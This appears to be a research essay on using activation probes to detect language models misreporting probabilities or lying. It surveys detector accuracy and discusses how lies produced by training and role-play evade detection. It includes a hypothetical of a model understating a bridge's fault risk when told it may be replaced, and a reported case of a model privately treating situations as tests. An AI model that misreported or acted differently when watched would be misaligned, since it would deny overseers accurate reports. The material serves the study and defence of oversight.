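OLMo-3 would suit an experiment that separates the two, because copies from different points in training are available for both the 7B and the 32B model. Researchers could give each copy the same questions about dice, coins and cards, with a few worked examples so that the early copies can answer. The average error of several stated probabilities per question would measure how well each copy judges probabilities. The researchers would then recover probabilities from every copy with the same method, choosing the layer on one set of questions and testing it on another.

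The most informative comparison would be between an early copy of the 32B model and a late copy of the 7B model whose stated probabilities have the same mean squared error, say 0.09. If the recovered probabilities also have an error of 0.09 in both models, size doesn't improve recovery when judging competence is equal. If their error is 0.09 for the 7B model but 0.05 for the 32B model, the larger model contains information that its answers don't reflect. Comparing early and late copies of the 7B model would show how much recovery improves with competence at a fixed size.

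Later copies have also had more training of every kind, so they would differ from earlier ones in more than judgment. A further test could train one finished model on probability problems about coins and cards, then test its answers and activations on problems about dice. If the probabilities it states and those recovered from its activations both improved, that would support the view that judgment limits recovery. If only the stated ones improved, the training would mostly have corrected how the model turns its estimate into an answer.

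## Checking a stated probability against an internal reading

A recovered probability could be used to check a stated one. Suppose a model reviewing a bridge design states a 0.10 chance of a serious fault, while a probe on its activations returns 0.45. The model may be misreporting, stating a lower risk than it represents internally. But the gap could also come from an output step that lowers all its stated probabilities, from a faulty probe, or from the model having no stable estimate for either number to match. We can distinguish these explanations only by making further comparisons.

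| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No stable estimate | Ask the question many times, in different words | The stated number and the reading both vary widely |
| Shifted output | Ask about the opposite event too | Both stated numbers are too low, so their sum is well below 1 |
| Faulty probe | Use similar questions with known answers | The reading is wrong where the stated number is right |
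| Misreporting | Change only what the model stands to gain | The stated number moves and the reading doesn't |

In the bridge example, an output step that subtracts 0.35 from every probability would give 0.10 for a fault and 0.20 for no fault. A model that deliberately understated the risk would more likely give 0.10 and 0.90. But a pair that sums to 1 doesn't prove misreporting, because honest but mistaken estimates can also sum to 1.

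Only the last comparison tests directly for misreporting. The prompt might add that the engineers will replace the model if it delays the project, with the evidence about the bridge unchanged. If the stated risk then falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the internal reading stays at 0.45, misreporting is the best explanation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to true-or-false statements. It counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the model gave it when instructed to deceive and answers the same question correctly without that instruction.

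### How large an innocent gap can be

The prompts in the dice study gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, but Zhu and colleagues still found a mean squared difference of 0.118 between Llama's stated and recovered probabilities. The square root is 0.34, so the two typically differed by about 34 percentage points.

Llama's answers and the internal readings were further from each other than either was from the truth. If their errors had been unrelated, the mean squared difference between them would have been the sum of their mean squared errors, 0.097 + 0.113 = 0.21. It was smaller, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between the errors. The answers and the readings therefore share some mistakes, either because both draw on the same flawed estimate or because both respond to the same misleading features of the question.

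Some of the gap is probably noise from drawing Llama's answers at random. Its average incoherence was 0.24. If noise caused all of that incoherence, each answer would have a standard deviation of about 0.24/1.13, or 0.21, and noise would account for 0.045 of the 0.118. Averaging many answers to each question would then reduce the typical gap to about 0.27, which is still large.

Gaps of this size would hide all but the most extreme misstatements. Suppose the gaps for honest reports follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.344. This can only be an approximation, because no gap can exceed 1. A check that flags 20% of honest reports would then need a cut-off of 1.28 × 0.344, or 0.44. It would catch 80% of misstatements only if they were off by about 0.73, such as stating 0.10 for an event that the model represents as 0.83. If the check could flag only 5% of honest reports,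 catching 80% of misstatements would require them to be off by about 0.96, which is nearly the whole scale.

Gemma's innocent gaps are probably much smaller, because its stated and recovered probabilities correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.56 for Llama. A cut-off chosen for one model could therefore be badly wrong for another.

### When misstatements are rare

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if misstatements are rare. Let π be the share of reports that are misstatements, s the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of honest reports that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

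πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Suppose 2% of reports are misstatements, and the check catches 80% of them while also flagging 20% of honest reports. Out of 1,000 reports, it flags 16 of the 20 misstatements and 196 of the 980 honest reports, so only 16 of the 212 flags, or 7.5%, are correct. If the check still catches 80% of misstatements but flags only 5% of honest reports, about 25% of its flags are correct. If it flags 1% of honest reports, 62% of its flags are correct.

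A check like this could still help people choose which reports to examine. In the first case, reviewing the flagged reports, about a fifth of the total, would find four-fifths of the misstatements, and only 0.5% of the unflagged reports would be misstatements. But someone who treated a flag as proof would be wrong more than nine times in ten. Running the same probe again wouldn't help much because it would tend to make the same errors, so a second check would need to fail on different cases.

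### Following changes instead of levels

Sarfati and colleagues avoided some of these problems by altering the evidence in a forecasting prompt and comparing the change in the stated probability with the change in a probe's reading. The probe was similar to the one in their calibration tests and estimated whether the forecaster's answer would turn out to be right.

The first experiment removed one news article at a time from 354 questions, which gave 1,303 cases. The stated probability, averaged over three runs, moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of them. In 107 of the 460, the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt. The second experiment added a misleading article, written by another language model, to each of 489 questions. The forecaster accepted the false evidence and mentioned it on 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning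 it on only 12, or 2.5%.

Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the change in the probe's reading had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the size of the change in the forecast. The reading and the forecast moved in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning hadn't changed, they did so 78.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The corresponding correlation between changes in the forecast and changes in the reasoning text was only 0.22, but it covers only the removal experiment, so it isn't quite comparable with the 0.57.

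Changes in a probe's readings can be informative even when the readings themselves are wrong, because subtraction removes any constant error. Suppose the model's internal estimate for each of two questions falls from 0.40 to 0.30. If the probe reads 0.20 too high on one question and 0.15 too low on the other, its readings fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and from 0.25 to 0.15. Both fall by the correct amount, 0.10. A scaling error would alter the size of the changes but not their direction. Subtraction removes the error only if it stays the same when the prompt changes, and removing an article from the prompt could change it.

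Sarfati and colleagues describe their probe as a lie detector for reasoning that leaves out what influenced the forecast. This is a narrower claim than detecting misreported forecasts, since a model can give an incomplete explanation and still state its actual estimate. The test also rewards the probe for agreeing with the stated forecast. A probe that only predicted the number the model was about to write would do extremely well on the test, but it would follow a misreported number as closely as one that matched the model's estimate. A detector of misreported probabilities must give the same reading even when the stated number moves away from the model's estimate.

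Some of the 107 cases may also be due to noise. If repeated forecasts from the same prompt had a standard deviation of only 0.066, the difference between two averages of three runs would exceed 0.05 about 35% of the time, which is the share observed in the removal experiment. When a forecast changes by chance, there is no hidden influence missing from the reasoning, but the output of a probe applied to the same runs could still change with the forecast.

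### Disagreement without a lie

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already questioned whether a disagreement between probe and answer was a sign of lying. Their paper *Cognitive Dissonance* compared the two on three sets of factual questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In its example, a model is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while the probe gives that answer a 0.9 chance of being incorrect.

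They divided the probability that each method assigned to the right answer into thirds, which produced nine combinations. Only the combination in which the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right looks like deception. In most disagreements, either the probe or the model was unsure. The probes were better calibrated, which often explained their advantage. On two of the three datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

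The two methods also succeeded on different questions. On science questions, GPT-J's own answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's were right 88.6% of the time, but a weighted average of their probabilities was right 90.5% of the time. Averaging Llama's stated and recovered dice probabilities could also be more accurate than using either alone. If each method captures information that the other misses, a gap between them is a reason to combine them and only weak evidence of lying.

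Confident contradictions were common only on the third dataset, a collection of true and false claims called CREAK. GPT-J was right on 50.4% of those claims, no better than guessing. Later work on output thresholds suggests that these contradictions need not be deception, because a strong lean towards "true" or "false" produces confident errors whatever the model represents. Liu and colleagues expected that a better prompt would change the CREAK results substantially. Newer models can also contradict a probe without deception, as Mistral-7B did when comparing numbers.

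In the same year, Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes failed on negated statements, and that adding hundreds of negated statements about companies to the training data did little to help with negated scientific facts. Their deeper objection was that even a probe that passed such tests might be detecting something close to truth, such as whether most people believe a statement. Labels can't rule this out if nearly all the true statements in the training data are also widely believed. The rule that probabilities of opposites sum to 1 can't rule it out either, because the chance that a claim is both true and widely believed and the chance that it is false or not widely believed also sum to 1.

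Later studies have answered part of this objection. Wu and Wei's truth probes worked on kinds of fact absent from the probes' training data, and the false statements in their study were plausible alternatives to the true ones. But Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth signals form strengthens the objection, because the signal they describe follows what the training text usually states. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also reports lie detectors relying on spurious correlations and failing when models play a role. Role-play is a serious difficulty for any check on honesty, because a model speaking as a character may represent what is true for the character.

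### Models told or trained to lie

The largest test across model sizes is *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute. They define a lie as a false statement made by a model that believes the opposite. They tested 31 open models, with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, on trivia questions that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half the prompts then encouraged honesty, and half encouraged lying for reasons ranging from pressure to role-play.

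They compared four detectors. One is another language model that reads the written reasoning and the answer. The Apollo probe, based on earlier work by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others, averages its scores over the activations for the answer. The did-you-lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no answer to whether its last message was a lie. The fourth doesn't use activations; it asks the model 50 unrelated yes-no questions and looks for a pattern in its output scores.

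The table reports the last three as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The index is from Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Index | Apollo | Did-you-lie | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
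| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 42 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (about 1 trillion) | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Across the models with an index score, each of the four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Size predicts detector performance less reliably. The Apollo probe did worse on Qwen3-32B than on Qwen3-14B, and all three detectors did better on the newer Qwen3.5-4B than on Qwen3-32B, which is eight times as large. Kimi-K2.6 has the highest index of the 31 models, but its detector scores are middling. As with truth probes, a model's family can matter as much as its size.

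Reading activations wasn't always better than reading outputs. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the output scores in the unrelated-questions detector with activations from the same questions, its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76. The activation version used a single fixed layer, so a better choice of layer might have narrowed the difference.

A model that lies because of its training may be harder to catch than one following an instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models, based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, to conceal something. One kind treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. They tested whether this belief was more than a memorised reply by giving the model new tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Replies from the newer Qwen version reflected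 the trained gender in 78% of these tasks.

On these models, every detector that didn't read the written reasoning got much worse. The second and third columns give median balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The last column shows that the Apollo probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest answers. But its cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. If the scores for lies and for honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would bring balanced accuracy to about 0.68. Finding that cut-off would require known lies from the same model, which an auditor wouldn't normally have.

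Small choices in how the cut-off is set can also distort published results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest text. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by setting the cut-off from the scores of individual tokens, even though a reply's score is the average over its tokens. When they set it from the scores of whole replies, the probe caught 73% of lies on one dataset instead of 96%.

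The did-you-lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told an ordinary model to conceal the user's gender, but it did worse when training had produced the same behaviour. The probe may partly detect the instruction to lie, which is absent when the behaviour comes from training. This could help explain why training makes lies harder to detect. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 even with the instruction, so it seems to miss this kind of lie altogether.

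Even the did-you-lie probe, with its score of 0.65, would be of limited use if lies were rare. At that score, a probe with a 5% false alarm rate would catch 35% of lies. If 2% of reports were lies, only one in eight flagged reports would be a lie.

The language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score is inflated because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. This problem is hard to avoid, because researchers can't show that a model is lying without other evidence of what it believes. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method already exposes.

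Without that evidence, a false statement may not be a lie. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations. It reported having each behaviour in 7 or 8 of 40 answers, while two newer Qwen models did so at most once. Llama seems to have had no reliable information about its own habits, so a probe reading that contradicted its answers wouldn't have shown that it was lying.

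### Where a check would be most useful

These tests barely cover the case where checking a stated probability would be most useful, which is when a strong model has a reason to misreport. In weak models, the internal reading is often poor, and large gaps between it and the stated probability arise without any misreporting. Smolin and Wilder found that when strong models cooperate, the probability they state already summarizes their other answers well. Neither the dice study nor the forecasting tests gave a strong model a reason to misreport, and the forecasting prompt explicitly rewarded accurate probabilities. Cooney and colleagues studied models that misreport, but those models lied by making false statements, not by misstating probabilities, and the trained ones came in only one size.

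The check could be much more sensitive with strong models, provided that the internal reading stays accurate when the model misreports. If the gap between the stated probability and the reading had a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.34 when the model is honest, a cut-off of 0.20 would keep false alarms to 5%, and the check would catch 80% of misstatements of about 0.28. But the drop in probe accuracy from instructed to trained lies suggests that a probe can become less accurate just when a model starts to misreport.

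When outcomes arrive quickly, comparing them with the stated probabilities is a simpler check. If a model's stated probability is 0.30 for each of 100 independent events and 45 of them happen, the count is more than three standard errors above the expected 30. This shows that the stated probabilities are too low without any reading of the model's activations, though it can't show whether the model was lying or mistaken. An internal reading is more valuable for rare events, or for decisions that people must make before the outcome is known.

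Dice would suit a direct test because the true chance and the model's honest answer are both available. Researchers could fit a probe or autoencoder on a strong open model's honest answers, then train the model to exaggerate the chance of winning a bet, without mentioning the exaggeration in the prompt. Suppose the stated chance of rolling a 5 rises from 0.17 to 0.50. If the internal reading stays near 0.17, that would be evidence that the check works. A rise to 0.50 would suggest either that the reading only predicts the stated answer or that training changed the model's underlying estimate. Bets and decisions about the same roll could help distinguish these explanations, and repeating the test on models of several sizes would show whether capability matters.

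Such checks are becoming more important because written reasoning may be a less dependable guide to newer models. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The best detector in Cooney and colleagues' tests on trained models depended on written reasoning.

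Anthropic has also developed tools that turn activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, and other methods supported the finding. This matters for any honesty test because a model might report accurately only in situations it treats as tests.

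As with the dice autoencoder, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description could help rebuild an activation and still misstate what the model represents. Lindsey writes that as models become harder to monitor through their outputs and written reasoning, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.
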